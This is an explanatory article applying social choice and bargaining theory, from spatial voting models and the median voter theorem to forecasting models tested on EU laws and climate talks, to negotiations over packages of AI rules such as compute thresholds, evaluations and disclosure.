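# Bargaining over packages of AI rules, and when the outcome cycles

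## The parties, the issues and the ways of deciding

In bargaining over AI rules, governments, legislators and AI developers settle several requirements for advanced AI models at the same time. Most such talks concern a threshold that determines which models the rules cover, evaluations of what those models can do, and disclosure of what their developers know. A party may accept a requirement it dislikes to get another it wants, so the result on each can depend on the rest. Most of the theory about such choices comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in the eighteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

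### What the parties negotiate

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which a model falls under a rule. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold as the technology changes. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10^26, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. That is ten times as much computation, so California's rule is laxer on this issue. Most of SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that also took in more than 500 million dollars,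 together with their affiliates, in the previous year.

Evaluations test a model's abilities and weaknesses. *Article 55* of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. SB 53 prescribes no particular test, but a large developer must publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors. The two laws therefore differ in how much they leave to the company, which is a separate issue from how many companies they cover.

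Disclosure rules determine who receives what information. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, regulators can ask for a model's technical documentation, companies that build on the model receive information about its capabilities and limits, and the public gets a summary of the training content. California puts more weight on publication and incident reporting. A developer must post a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and it must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

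Proposals for a US federal law combine the same elements in different proportions. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Part of the dispute over the bill is about what states may still require on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) discusses which of these rules the industry would concede in exchange for a single national standard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress, as the law firm Baker Botts reports in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. It would also override some state laws on the same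 subjects.

### Issues and packages

An issue is one matter to settle, represented as a scale from lax to strict. A package combines one position on each issue, and the parties adopt or reject it as a whole.

The same legislators, with unchanged preferences, can pass every rule when they vote issue by issue and reject all of them when they vote on a package. Suppose five legislators consider a low compute threshold, deep evaluations and wide disclosure. Two want all three. The third wants only the low threshold, the fourth only the evaluations and the fifth only the disclosure. In separate votes, each rule passes three to two. Now suppose they vote instead on one bill containing all three rules, with no rules as the alternative. If each legislator cares equally about every issue, the last three vote the bill down because each dislikes two of its three parts. Miller (2015), in *Complexities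 of Majority Voting*, presents this pattern as the Ostrogorski paradox, with voters choosing between party platforms.

Real scales have many steps between yes and no. In this example, three parties, A, B and C, bargain over two issues, each scored from 0 (no rule) to 10. Issue 1 is how many models the threshold covers, with 10 being the widest coverage. A lower threshold covers more models, so it gets a higher number. Issue 2 is how deep the evaluations go. The numbers are invented and do not correspond to any actual law.

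A party's ideal point is the package it likes best. Party A's is (2,2), a light rule on both issues. Party B's is (8,2): it wants to reach many models but to ask little of each. Party C, at (5,8), would cover a moderate number of models and test them thoroughly. Each party prefers whichever package lies nearer to its ideal point. For a package with coverage $x_1$ and depth $x_2$, and a party whose ideal point is $(a_1, a_2)$, the distance is

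$$d = \sqrt{(x_1 - a_1)^2 + (x_2 - a_2)^2}.$$

Political scientists call this set-up a spatial model, and they call preferences based only on straight-line distance Euclidean preferences. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model*, describes it as a common framework for theories of legislative and electoral choice. It is useful here because "wide but shallow" and "narrow but deep" occupy different positions in the model, whereas a single word such as "strict" could describe both.

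The parties are considering three packages. P covers a moderate number of models and requires shallow tests. Q covers slightly fewer models and requires slightly deeper tests. R covers more models than either P or Q and requires deeper tests than both.

| Package | Coverage | Depth | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
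| Q | 4 | 3 | 2.24 | 4.12 | 5.10 |
| R | 6 | 5 | 5.00 | 3.61 | 3.16 |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 2.83 | 8.25 | 9.43 |

A smaller number means the party likes the package more. B's distance from Q, for instance, is the square root of 4² + 1², or 4.12, and its distance from P is 3.00, so B prefers P to Q.

The last row is the status quo, which applies if the parties reach no agreement. In the example it is (0,0), no rule on either issue. Actual negotiators rarely start with no existing rules. If Congress fails to pass a federal law on frontier models, SB 53 and other state laws remain in force, so how bad failure would be for each party depends on what it thinks of those laws.

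The distance formula also gives both issues equal weight, so it ignores differences in salience, which is how much a party cares about one issue compared with the others. If B cared much more about coverage (issue 1), so that the squared gap on that issue counted four times, its distance from P would rise to 6.00 and its distance from R to 5.00. B would then prefer R to P, the reverse of its ranking in the table, although its ideal point had not moved. Predicting how a government will vote on a compromise therefore requires knowing how much it cares about each issue, as well as what it wants.

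The formula also makes preferences separable, meaning that a party's best choice on one issue does not depend on what the parties choose on another. Party A likes an evaluation depth of 2 best whether the threshold covers ten models or a thousand. Many real preferences would not be separable. A regulator with a fixed number of expert staff might want deep evaluations if the law covers five models and shallow ones if it covers fifty, so it could not name a best depth until the threshold was set.

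### Three ways of deciding

The distances describe what the parties want, and the decision rule determines which of them have to agree. The most familiar rule is a vote by majority or qualified majority. Miller treats the different majority requirements as one family with a quota *q*, the share of voters who must prefer a proposal before it replaces the status quo. Absolute majority rule requires more than half. A two-thirds rule among nine voters requires six, so four can block. If a proposal misses the quota, the status quo stays, so every quota above a bare majority gives the existing rules an advantage over their rivals. Votes can also be weighted, and Miller's examples include the EU's Council of Ministers, in which national governments vote. A, B and C have one vote each, so any quota up to two thirds requires two of them and any higher quota requires all three.

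At a quota of one, every party must consent. This is simply the highest possible quota, but it changes the bargaining because each party now has a veto, the power to keep the status quo by refusing. The others can't outvote a party with a veto, so they have to offer it something better than no agreement. Vetoes also appear in systems that otherwise run on majorities. When Connecticut's legislature passed a broad AI bill in 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked the governor to veto it. Broadband Breakfast reports that he signed it anyway.

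Elsewhere each party chooses whether to join. Those that join go ahead without the others, which are not bound by the agreement. One example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The company X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all. As X's choice shows, a party may be able to accept only part of a package when the agreement is divided into chapters.

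The consequences of staying out of an agreement depend partly on whether a law backs it. Under the AI Act, a provider that does not follow the code (or, once one exists, a harmonised European standard) must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. Meta's refusal therefore changed how it must prove that it meets its legal duties, but not the duties themselves. When no law backs an agreement, parties are freer to stay out.

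### The paradox of voting

Majority rule has a strong claim when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is then the only rule that meets four conditions, which Miller lists. It treats all voters alike, and it treats both options alike. It deadlocks only when the vote is so close that changing any single vote would break the deadlock. And a vote for an option never hurts that option.

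With three options the difficulty begins. Three voters rank x, y and z as follows:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, so x defeats y by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, so y defeats z by the same margin. Voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x, so z defeats x, also by two to one. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's pairwise choices form a cycle. This is the paradox of voting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* credits to Condorcet's work of 1785.

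A majority winner is a package that no other package defeats in a pairwise majority vote. Ties aside, the literature calls this a Condorcet winner. The three voters in the table have no majority winner because their options form a cycle, a set in which every option loses to another under the decision rule. No option is final, because for each one, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative.

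The core is the set of packages that no group with the power to decide would replace. It is a broader idea than the majority winner because it applies to any decision rule. Under majority rule, any two of the three voters can decide, and the core in the table is empty. Under unanimity, the same rankings put all three options in the core, since every possible switch has at least one voter against it, and whichever option is in place stays there. Raising the quota never shrinks the core, but it can leave the group stuck with an option that most of its members would like to replace.

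When three voters each hold one of the six possible strict rankings of three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, about 5.6 percent, produce a cycle. This calculation treats every ranking as equally likely. Governments and companies do not form their views on AI at random, so the figure is a poor guide to how often any actual negotiation will cycle. That frequency depends on how the parties' preferences align and on how many packages they are considering.

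Theorists give four accounts of where parties like A, B and C end up. They may settle on a single scale of stringency at the position of the median party, which has no more than half of the others on either side of it. They may never settle, because some majority always prefers another package. The result may depend on the agenda setter, who chooses which packages come to a vote and in what order. Or the parties may trade concessions across issues until everyone with a veto prefers the deal to the status quo. All four accounts can start from the same ideal points and table of distances, but they differ on what, if anything, makes one package final.

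## The view that a single scale of stringency predicts the outcome

If the parties disagree only about how strict a law should be, majority voting settles on one package. The economist Duncan Black proved this in 1948, in what became the median voter theorem. The theorem covers an odd number of parties voting by majority on packages that all lie on one scale. Each party must also have single-peaked preferences, meaning it has one favourite position and likes packages less and less as they move away from it in either direction. The package at the median party's favourite position then defeats every other package in a pairwise vote.

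The median party's ideal point, *m*, defeats any stricter package *y*. The median party votes for *m*, and so does every party whose ideal point is laxer than *m*, because *y* is further from what it wants, in the same direction. Together, these parties make up more than half of the voters. The same argument, with "lax" and "strict" swapped, shows that *m* defeats any laxer package.

Only the order of the parties matters. If the strictest party raised its demand from 8 to 10, the median would not move, so the party would gain nothing by exaggerating.

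Even on one issue, majority voting can cycle if just one party's preferences are not single-peaked. An advocacy group might want deep evaluations but think shallow ones are worse than none, because a weak test would falsely reassure the public. On a scale of evaluation depth, it ranks 10 first, 0 second and 5 last, which gives it two peaks. Suppose a developer ranks 0 first, 5 second and 10 last, and a government ranks 5 first, 10 second and 0 last. Then 10 defeats 0, 0 defeats 5 and 5 defeats 10, each by two votes to one.

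### Several issues on one line

The theorem can apply to a law with several parts if the parties' ideal points lie on one line. In the running example they form a triangle, with A at (2,2), B at (8,2) and C at (5,8). Suppose instead that A wants (2,2), C wants (5,5) and B wants (8,8). Coverage and depth are still separate issues, but any party that wants to cover more models also wants to test them more deeply. C is the median party, and its ideal point defeats every other package, including those off the line between A and B.

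For any rival package, the points equally far from it and from (5,5) form a dividing line, and parties on the (5,5) side vote for (5,5). C is on that side because its position is exactly (5,5). A and B lie in opposite directions from C along one straight line. The dividing line can cross that line at most once, so it cannot separate both of them from C. At least one of them therefore votes with C, and (5,5) gets at least two of the three votes. The distances for the packages from the earlier table show this pattern.

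| Package | Distance from A (2,2) | Distance from C (5,5) | Distance from B (8,8) | Who prefers (5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5) | 4.24 | 0.00 | 4.24 | |
| P (5,2) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.71 | B and C |
| Q (4,3) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 6.40 | B and C |
| R (6,5) | 5.00 | 1.00 | 3.61 | A and C |
| Status quo (0,0) | 2.83 | 7.07 | 11.31 | B and C |

The argument also holds for more than two issues. For a law with forty clauses, each party has a list of forty preferred positions. If all the lists lie on one straight line, the median party's list still wins.

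Small departures from the line break the exact result, but a single vote can then move the outcome only a short distance. If C wanted (5,5.5) instead, A and B would both prefer (5.25,5.25), and C's ideal point would lose. Every package that A and B both prefer to C's ideal point lies within about 0.7 points of it, though a chain of further votes could lead further away.

The prediction holds when positions on all issues move together. This could happen if one attitude, such as trust in developers, shapes a party's view of every rule. Whether positions on AI follow this pattern is an empirical question.

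The prediction also holds when all issues but one are already settled. In the original triangle, if an earlier law has fixed evaluation depth at 2, the parties' favourite levels of coverage are 2, 5 and 8. The median is 5, so the result is (5,2), which is package P. If coverage had been fixed at 5 instead, the favourite depths would be 2, 2 and 8, with a median of 2, so the result would again be P. Once P is in place, no majority wants to change either issue alone.

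But a majority wants to change both issues at once. The original table of distances shows that A and C each prefer Q, at (4,3), to P. P is final only if the procedure keeps the issues separate. Even then, the result depends on separable preferences, because otherwise a change on one issue could shift the median on the other.

The outcome also depends on the decision rule. In the lined-up example, A is closer to having no rule at all (a distance of 2.83) than to (5,5) (4.24). Under majority rule, B and C outvote A. If A had a veto, it would refuse (5,5), and the strictest package it would accept on the line between the parties would be (4,4).

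### Forecasting one issue at a time

Political scientists who forecast negotiations usually give each issue its own scale, from 0 to 100, and predict the outcome on each. This is a weaker assumption than a single scale for the whole law. On disclosure, for example, 0 might mean that developers disclose nothing, 40 that they report to a regulator and 100 that they publish everything. Experts then estimate each party's position, how much the issue matters to that party and how much influence it has over the others. The numbers have to represent political distance, so a move from 20 to 40 should be as large a concession as a move from 60 to 80.

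The simplest forecast from these inputs is the compromise model. Van den Bos devised it in 1991 to predict decisions in the European Community, according to Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004), in *Bargaining in the European Union and Shifts in Actors' Policy Positions*. It takes the mean of the parties' positions, giving more weight to parties that have more influence and care more about the issue. In the form that Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, gives, the predicted outcome on issue $k$ is

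$$O_k = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_{ik}\, x_{ik}}{\sum_i p_i\, s_{ik}},$$

where $x_{ik}$ is party $i$'s position on the issue, $s_{ik}$ is the salience of the issue to that party, and $p_i$ is the party's influence.

With equal weights, the original example gives a coverage of (2 + 8 + 5)/3 = 5 and a depth of (2 + 2 + 8)/3 = 4, so the forecast is (5,4), whereas the medians give (5,2). If C cared twice as much about depth as the others, its position would count double and the predicted depth would rise to (2 + 2 + 16)/4 = 5. Unlike a median, a mean also responds to exaggeration. C would raise the equal-weight depth forecast from 4 to 4.67 by demanding a depth of 10 rather than 8. Golub lists the lack of any penalty for extreme positions among the model's notable features.

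The reason for using a mean comes from bargaining theory and has little to do with voting. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. Suppose that an agreement at $x$ is worth $K - (x - x_i)^2$ more to party $i$ than failure, where $K$ is the cost of failure, and write $w_i$ for the party's weight (influence times salience). Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising its logarithm, and when $K$ is very large,

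$$\sum_i w_i \log\left(K - (x - x_i)^2\right) \approx \sum_i w_i \left(\log K - \frac{(x - x_i)^2}{K}\right).$$

The right-hand side is greatest where the weighted sum of squared distances is smallest, which is at the weighted mean. The political scientist Christopher Achen derived this approximation. It applies when every party considers failure much worse than any agreement under discussion, so that even a weak party's consent is worth making concessions for.

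### Challenges and concessions

The compromise model does not describe how the parties reach the mean. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, built a model that specifies their moves. Arregui and colleagues call it the challenge model. According to *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita 2011), it handles one issue at a time and examines every pair of parties.

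Take A and B bargaining over coverage alone, with A at 2, B at 8 and C in the middle at 5. A first decides whether to challenge B, that is, to demand that B adopt A's position. If it does, B gives in with probability $1 - s_B$, where $s_B$ is B's salience for the issue. If B resists, A wins with probability $P$, which depends on the influence of the two parties and the support each expects from others. The expected value of a challenge is

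$$E_{\text{challenge}} = (1 - s_B)\,U_{\text{win}} + s_B\left[P\,U_{\text{win}} + (1 - P)\,U_{\text{lose}}\right].$$

If A waits, its position relative to B stays the same with probability $Q$, which the model sets at one half when there is no better information. Otherwise B moves, and the model assumes that a party that moves without pressure moves towards the median. The expected value of waiting is

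$$E_{\text{wait}} = Q\,U_{\text{same}} + (1 - Q)\left[T\,U_{\text{better}} + (1 - T)\,U_{\text{worse}}\right],$$

where $T$ is the probability that the move helps A. B is on the far side of the median from A, so any drift to the middle brings it closer to A, and $T$ is 1.

In an invented example, winning is worth 1 to A, losing 0, no change 0.5 and an improvement 0.7, which makes waiting worth 0.60. If A would win a contest with probability 0.4 and B's salience is 0.8, a challenge is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, so A does better to wait. If B's salience is only 0.5, the challenge is worth 0.70 and A makes it, so a party that cares little about an issue attracts demands on it.

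Each party makes the same calculation for itself and estimates its opponent's. The parties then make demands, accept or refuse each other's, and start a new round from their revised positions. Concessions are not binding, so a party may abandon one when a better opportunity appears. The parties stop when they would lose more from another round than they expect to gain.

The 2011 model, the Predictioneer's Game, adds uncertainty about what the other parties are like. A party doesn't know whether its opponent would rather coerce than compromise, or whether it would retaliate or give in if someone coerced it. It starts with even odds on each question and revises them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In each encounter:

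1. One party may propose that the other change its position.
2. The other accepts or makes a counter-proposal.
3. The first party then offers a compromise or tries to coerce the other at some cost.
4. If it offered a compromise, the other can settle or try coercion itself.
5. A party under coercion either retaliates or gives in.

After each round, a party's new position is the weighted mean of the credible proposals it received. The model needs one more input than its predecessor, a score for how much a party prefers reaching some agreement to holding its position. Like the earlier model, it treats each issue separately. Bueno de Mesquita warns that both versions are less likely to work where the same parties meet repeatedly and trade votes, because side deals shape the outcome.

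The earlier model is reputed to be right about 90 percent of the time. The figure comes from an evaluation by Stanley Feder at the US Central Intelligence Agency, and the reported record covers more than 1,700 cases. Bueno de Mesquita himself says the figure's meaning is unclear because most of the reports do not explain how they measured accuracy. Kesten Green pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90 percent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that the model was exactly right in about 60 percent of cases, twice as often as those analysts. An undefined success rate is poor evidence for or against the model. Comparisons on shared data with a published measure of error are more useful.

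### Tests on European Union laws

The main data set for such comparisons comes from Thomson, Stokman and colleagues in *The European Union Decides* (2006). Its first version covers 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals from when the EU had fifteen members. Researchers interviewed people close to the negotiations, often participants, who identified the issues and placed each government, the European Commission, the European Parliament and the final outcome on scales from 0 to 100. A later version extends the data to 125 proposals.

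Bueno de Mesquita compared several forecasts on all 162 issues. The errors below are in points on the 100-point scale. Those for the compromise model and his own two models come from runs that give all parties equal influence.

| Forecast | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining solution with salience | 19.5 | not reported |
| Compromise model | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 model | 22.8 | 12.7 |
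| Position of the median party | 28.2 | 20.0 |
| Bueno de Mesquita's earlier model | 30.2 | 20.5 |

Applying Black's theorem directly to each issue means predicting the median party's position, which does worse than predicting the mean. The median does better on the 37 issues where the EU had no existing policy to fall back on. Half of its forecasts on these issues fell within 5 points of the outcome, the best result of any method by that measure, but a few large misses raised its average error to 19.8.

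The data contained no scores for the 2011 model's extra input, so Bueno de Mesquita gave every party a value of 50, which put the model at a disadvantage. On nine further issues with complete data, its average error was 8.9 points, against 11.8 for the weighted mean. When he replaced the real scores on those nine issues with 50, the model's error rose to about 22. This suggests that the extra information improves the model's predictions, but nine issues is a small sample, and Bueno de Mesquita was testing his own model.

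Golub is unimpressed by the compromise model's lead. When researchers measure each government's influence by its formal voting power, the model typically misses by 17 to 27 points, depending on the voting rule and procedure. The plain mean of the positions, which uses no information on influence or salience, is just as accurate. He also notes that governments with more votes get outcomes no closer to their own positions than small ones do, and several studies have found that they do worse.

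*Evidence with insight*, the book's concluding chapter by Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, explains why outcomes fall between the parties' positions even when a majority could get its way. EU governments prefer consensus and will need one another's help on later laws, so they make concessions to those they could outvote. Models that treat each decision as a one-off contest under the formal rules made the worst predictions. Bueno de Mesquita's earlier model did only slightly better. It had matched the compromise model in a smaller study in 1994, a result Schneider and colleagues attribute to luck.

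Arregui and colleagues studied how parties' positions changed during bargaining, using the 28 proposals (72 issues) for which they knew those positions both at the start and just before adoption. Parties often shifted, and compromise and exchange (two parties swapping concessions on different issues) explained the shifts better than challenges did.

None of this supports the idea that positions in EU politics fall along one scale of stringency. Schneider and colleagues report that a single dimension accounts for only a third of the variation in the parties' positions. The book also included a model that reduced all the disputed issues in a proposal to one dimension before applying the voting rules, and the model's average error was high. Forecasts are more accurate when they treat the issues separately and predict a middle position on each.

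That ranking of models may partly reflect errors in the data. Slapin, in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, simulated 150 issues on which one party makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal and the other accepts or rejects it. He then added random errors to the recorded positions and tested whether the procedural model that had generated the outcomes explained them better than the Nash solution did. With a typical error of 2 points, the analysis always picked the right model. At 4 points it did so in 77 percent of runs, and at 8 points in fewer than 2 percent. Errors hurt the Nash solution less because it is close to an average, in which errors in different parties' positions partly cancel out. Slapin thinks 8 points is about the least error to expect in the EU data.

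Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) disagree. In *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error*, they repeat the exercise with simulated preferences that look more like the real ones. They find that if decisions had followed the procedural model, that model would have made the most accurate predictions even with large errors in the data.

A later study suggests another reason why procedural models do badly. Franchino and Mariotto (2022), in *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, examined 35 disputed issues from the EU's rules on national budgets and deficits between 1997 and 2013. The compromise model again had the lowest average error, 18.5 points. A procedural model that treated the existing rule on each issue as the fallback had an average error of 31.4. They then assumed that failing to agree would be so damaging that no government would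 block a deal to keep the existing rule. In this version of the procedural model, the Commission gets its preferred option among those that the parties with the power to decide would not agree to replace. This version had an average error of 20.0. It came closer to the outcome than the compromise model on 18 issues, did worse on 11 and tied on 6.

Franchino and Mariotto attribute the difference to the practical consequences of failing to agree. Governments that reject a package lose all of it, so what they stand to lose probably depends on the whole package rather than any single clause. In 1997, failure to agree would probably have kept some countries out of the euro. Forecasts that compare each clause with its own legal fallback therefore underestimate how much the parties will concede. Anyone forecasting negotiations over AI rules has to assess the status quo for the package as a whole,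 even when predicting each issue separately.

One of Franchino and Mariotto's methods, which minimises the largest loss to any party, produced forecasts very close to 50 on almost every issue, with an average error of 30.7 points. That amounts to guessing the midpoint, and the compromise model's average error of 18.5 is clearly better. But the costly-status-quo model fell from second-best to third-worst when they added growing random errors to the positions, so Slapin's concern has some merit even if his simulation exaggerated it.

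### Forecasts for the climate talks

The EU tests mostly applied models to decisions whose outcomes were already known. Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead published forecasts for the Paris climate conference of December 2015 before the final round began (*Predicting Paris*, 2016). They defined 13 issues, including the volume of climate finance and the legal form of countries' obligations, and identified 16 stakeholders, all major countries or negotiating blocs. They estimated positions from 185 documents and interviews with negotiators. Separately, they invited 104 experts to predict the outcome on each issue, and 38 did.

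| Forecast for Paris | Average error over 13 issues |
|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts' predictions | 14.9 |
| Exchange Model, trades within related groups of issues | 18.6 |
| Predictioneer's Game, each issue separate | 19.5 |
| A typical individual expert | 20.8 |
| Exchange Model, trades across all issues | 24.4 |

These errors are for slightly revised forecasts, because Sprinz and colleagues later gave both models the same estimates of influence to make the comparison fair. The average of the experts came closer than the typical individual expert on all 13 issues, since optimists and pessimists cancelled each other out. The differences between the models were not statistically significant, and 13 issues are too few to establish whether negotiators in Paris settled them separately or traded across them.

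Results varied widely between issues. On the volume of climate finance, the Predictioneer's Game forecast 55, the experts' forecasts averaged 17, and the outcome was 20. On the emissions goal for 2100, the model's forecast of 85 was much closer to the outcome of 80 than the experts' 33.

Those outcomes are themselves judgments. Sprinz and colleagues asked 12 outside experts to score the final text, and six replied. Their answers differed by more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues, so the research team did the scoring. Some of the disagreement may come from the survey, but some may come from the text, because negotiators often use vague wording to reach agreement. A negotiator told the team that delegates spent much of a follow-up conference in May 2016 working out what governments had decided in Paris. A forecaster would have the same difficulty scoring an AI agreement that requires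 "appropriate" evaluations.

The forecasts for the 2009 Copenhagen conference addressed whether there would be a deal at all. Frans Stokman, using the Exchange Model, predicted that two issues would block a comprehensive agreement: whether the new treaty would extend the Kyoto Protocol, the existing climate treaty, and whether developing countries would have to make verifiable cuts in emissions. Bueno de Mesquita was also pessimistic, and the conference failed to produce the treaty. A list of predicted positions, one for each issue, would not have been enough to show that the negotiations would fail.

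### Accuracy and stability

A model that predicts each issue separately always produces a package, even when a majority would vote to replace it. In the original example, the compromise model predicts (5,4). A and B are both 3.61 away from that package but only 3.00 away from P, at (5,2), so they would vote together to replace it with P, which has shallower evaluations. If three real governments with these preferences adopted (5,4), the forecast would be correct, but a majority would still prefer another package. Something other than majority preference would have to keep the agreement in place, such as a habit of consensus or the difficulty of reopening the talks.

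Typical errors are also too large for a forecast to distinguish between the competing packages. An average miss of 20 points on a 100-point scale is 2 points on the example's scale, and P, Q and R all lie within 2 points of (5,4) on both issues. A forecast of (5,4) would therefore be at least as accurate as average whichever of the three the parties chose, even though Q defeats P and the parties disagree sharply about all three.

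The accuracy that these models do have indicates that outcomes tend to fall between the parties' positions, and that governments without the votes to block a law still get concessions. This counts against the idea that whoever happens to hold a majority at the end takes everything. It is equally compatible with a stable package and with the parties having stopped at one of several central packages that could each have won.

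The choice of cases adds to the uncertainty. Schneider and colleagues point out that the original EU data contain only proposals that reached a decision, not those that the Commission withdrew or governments postponed. Talks in which no package could hold a majority might well have ended in withdrawal or postponement. Even for adopted laws, the data record only one outcome on each issue. To find a cycle, researchers would also need to know which other packages the parties considered and which of them a majority preferred to the final text.

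## The view that several issues make majority outcomes cycle

In the running example, the distances show how each party ranks every package, including packages that never come to a vote. These rankings are enough to show that no package would survive majority voting. P, Q and R already form a cycle. The figures in brackets are each party's distance before and after the change.

| Change | Votes for | Votes against |
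|---|---|---|
| P (5,2) to Q (4,3) | A (3.00 to 2.24), C (6.00 to 5.10) | B (3.00 to 4.12) |
| Q (4,3) to R (6,5) | B (4.12 to 3.61), C (5.10 to 3.16) | A (2.24 to 5.00) |
| R (6,5) to P (5,2) | A (5.00 to 3.00), B (3.61 to 3.00) | C (3.16 to 6.00) |

A and C agree on Q because it gives A slightly narrower coverage and C slightly deeper tests. B and C then agree on R, which restores the coverage B wanted and gives C much more depth. A and B have no use for that depth, so they go back to P. No party changes its preferences, and each is in the majority in two of the three votes.

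No fourth package would end the cycle. If a package is off the line through A's and B's ideal points, both gain from any small move straight towards that line, because it brings the package nearer to both points. The same is true for B and C, and for A and C. A package could be final only if it lay on all three lines, but the lines form a triangle and have no point in common.

### Plott's condition

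The economist Charles Plott worked out in 1967 when a package can avoid defeat by any other in a majority vote. With an odd number of voters, one must like the package best, and the others must form pairs whose members lie in exactly opposite directions from it. A change that brings the package closer to one member of a pair then takes it further from the other, so no proposal can win more than half of the votes. With three parties, one must sit exactly between the other two, as C did when the ideal points lay on one line.

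The pairing is fragile, as an example with five parties shows. One party is at (5,4), one pair is at (2,2) and (8,6), and another pair is at (8,2) and (2,6). Nothing defeats (5,4). But if the party at (8,6) wants slightly deeper evaluations and moves to (8,6.5), it joins the parties at (2,2) and (2,6) in preferring (4.9,4.13) to (5,4), which then loses three to two. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, uses the same kind of small shift to show that Plott's construction is not robust under majority rule.

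An equivalent test uses median lines, which are lines with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that, when preferences are Euclidean and the number of voters is odd, the winner between two packages is the one closer to the median line perpendicular to the line joining them. No rival can therefore defeat a package if and only if every median line passes through it. On a single scale there is only one median point, so no rival can defeat it, which is Black's theorem. In two dimensions there is a median line for every direction, and they rarely all cross at one point. The sides of the triangle ABC, for example, are three median lines with no common point.

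The difficulty remains even with thousands of voters. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended Plott's condition to a continuous distribution of voters. Its version requires that, for any cone of directions from the package, the share of voters who want to move that way equals the share who want to move the opposite way.

Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, explains the intuition as trading across issues. A party can concede on an issue it cares less about in return for a gain on one it cares more about, so with more issues there are more ways to form a majority against the status quo.

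Majority voting can be more stable when the number of voters is even. Suppose a fourth government, D, joins the talks and wants (5,4). A majority is now three of the four. D won't vote to leave (5,4), and A, B and C never all gain by leaving it, because it lies inside their triangle. It is therefore in the core, and the core survives small shifts in anyone's ideal point. Yet (5,4) does not defeat every rival. It ties with P, which A and B prefer, while C and D prefer (5,4). In *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) proved that in cases of this kind, with an even number of voters, at least four, and a single package in the core, a finite chain of majority votes leads to that package from any starting point. From P, for example, A, C and D can vote for Q, and then B, C and D can vote for (5,4).

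### How far a chain of votes can lead

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that, if voters have Euclidean preferences and no package is unbeaten, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any package to any other. At each step, a majority prefers the new package to the one it replaces.

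In the example, three votes are enough to get from Q back to having no rules at all.

| Package | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Who prefers it to the package above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q (4,3) | 2.24 | 4.12 | 5.10 | |
| (9,5) | 7.62 | 3.16 | 5.00 | B and C |
| (1,8) | 6.08 | 9.22 | 4.00 | A and C |
| Status quo (0,0) | 2.83 | 8.25 | 9.43 | A and B |

All three parties prefer Q to the status quo. Each vote in the chain has majority support, yet the group ends up with an outcome that all three consider worse than the one it started with.

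The method behind the chain works for any starting point. Each move uses a median line that has both the current package and the centre of the group on the same side. The package loses to every point on the straight path between itself and its mirror image across that line, and the image is further from the centre than the package. The new package is placed just short of the image, and the next move uses another median line. The three moves in the table cross the lines BC, AC and AB in turn. With enough moves the chain can go as far out as one likes, and from far enough out a majority will accept almost any destination. McKelvey's space has no edges, so a chain may pass through packages that are off the scale, though this one doesn't.

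McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) dropped the assumption about distances. It assumed only that each voter's preferences are continuous, so that tiny changes in a package never cause jumps in how much the voter likes it, and that no two voters have the same preferences in any small region. Under these conditions, virtually all packages generally belong to one cycle. The same holds for other decision rules under which one side can always decide, however the voters split into two sides.

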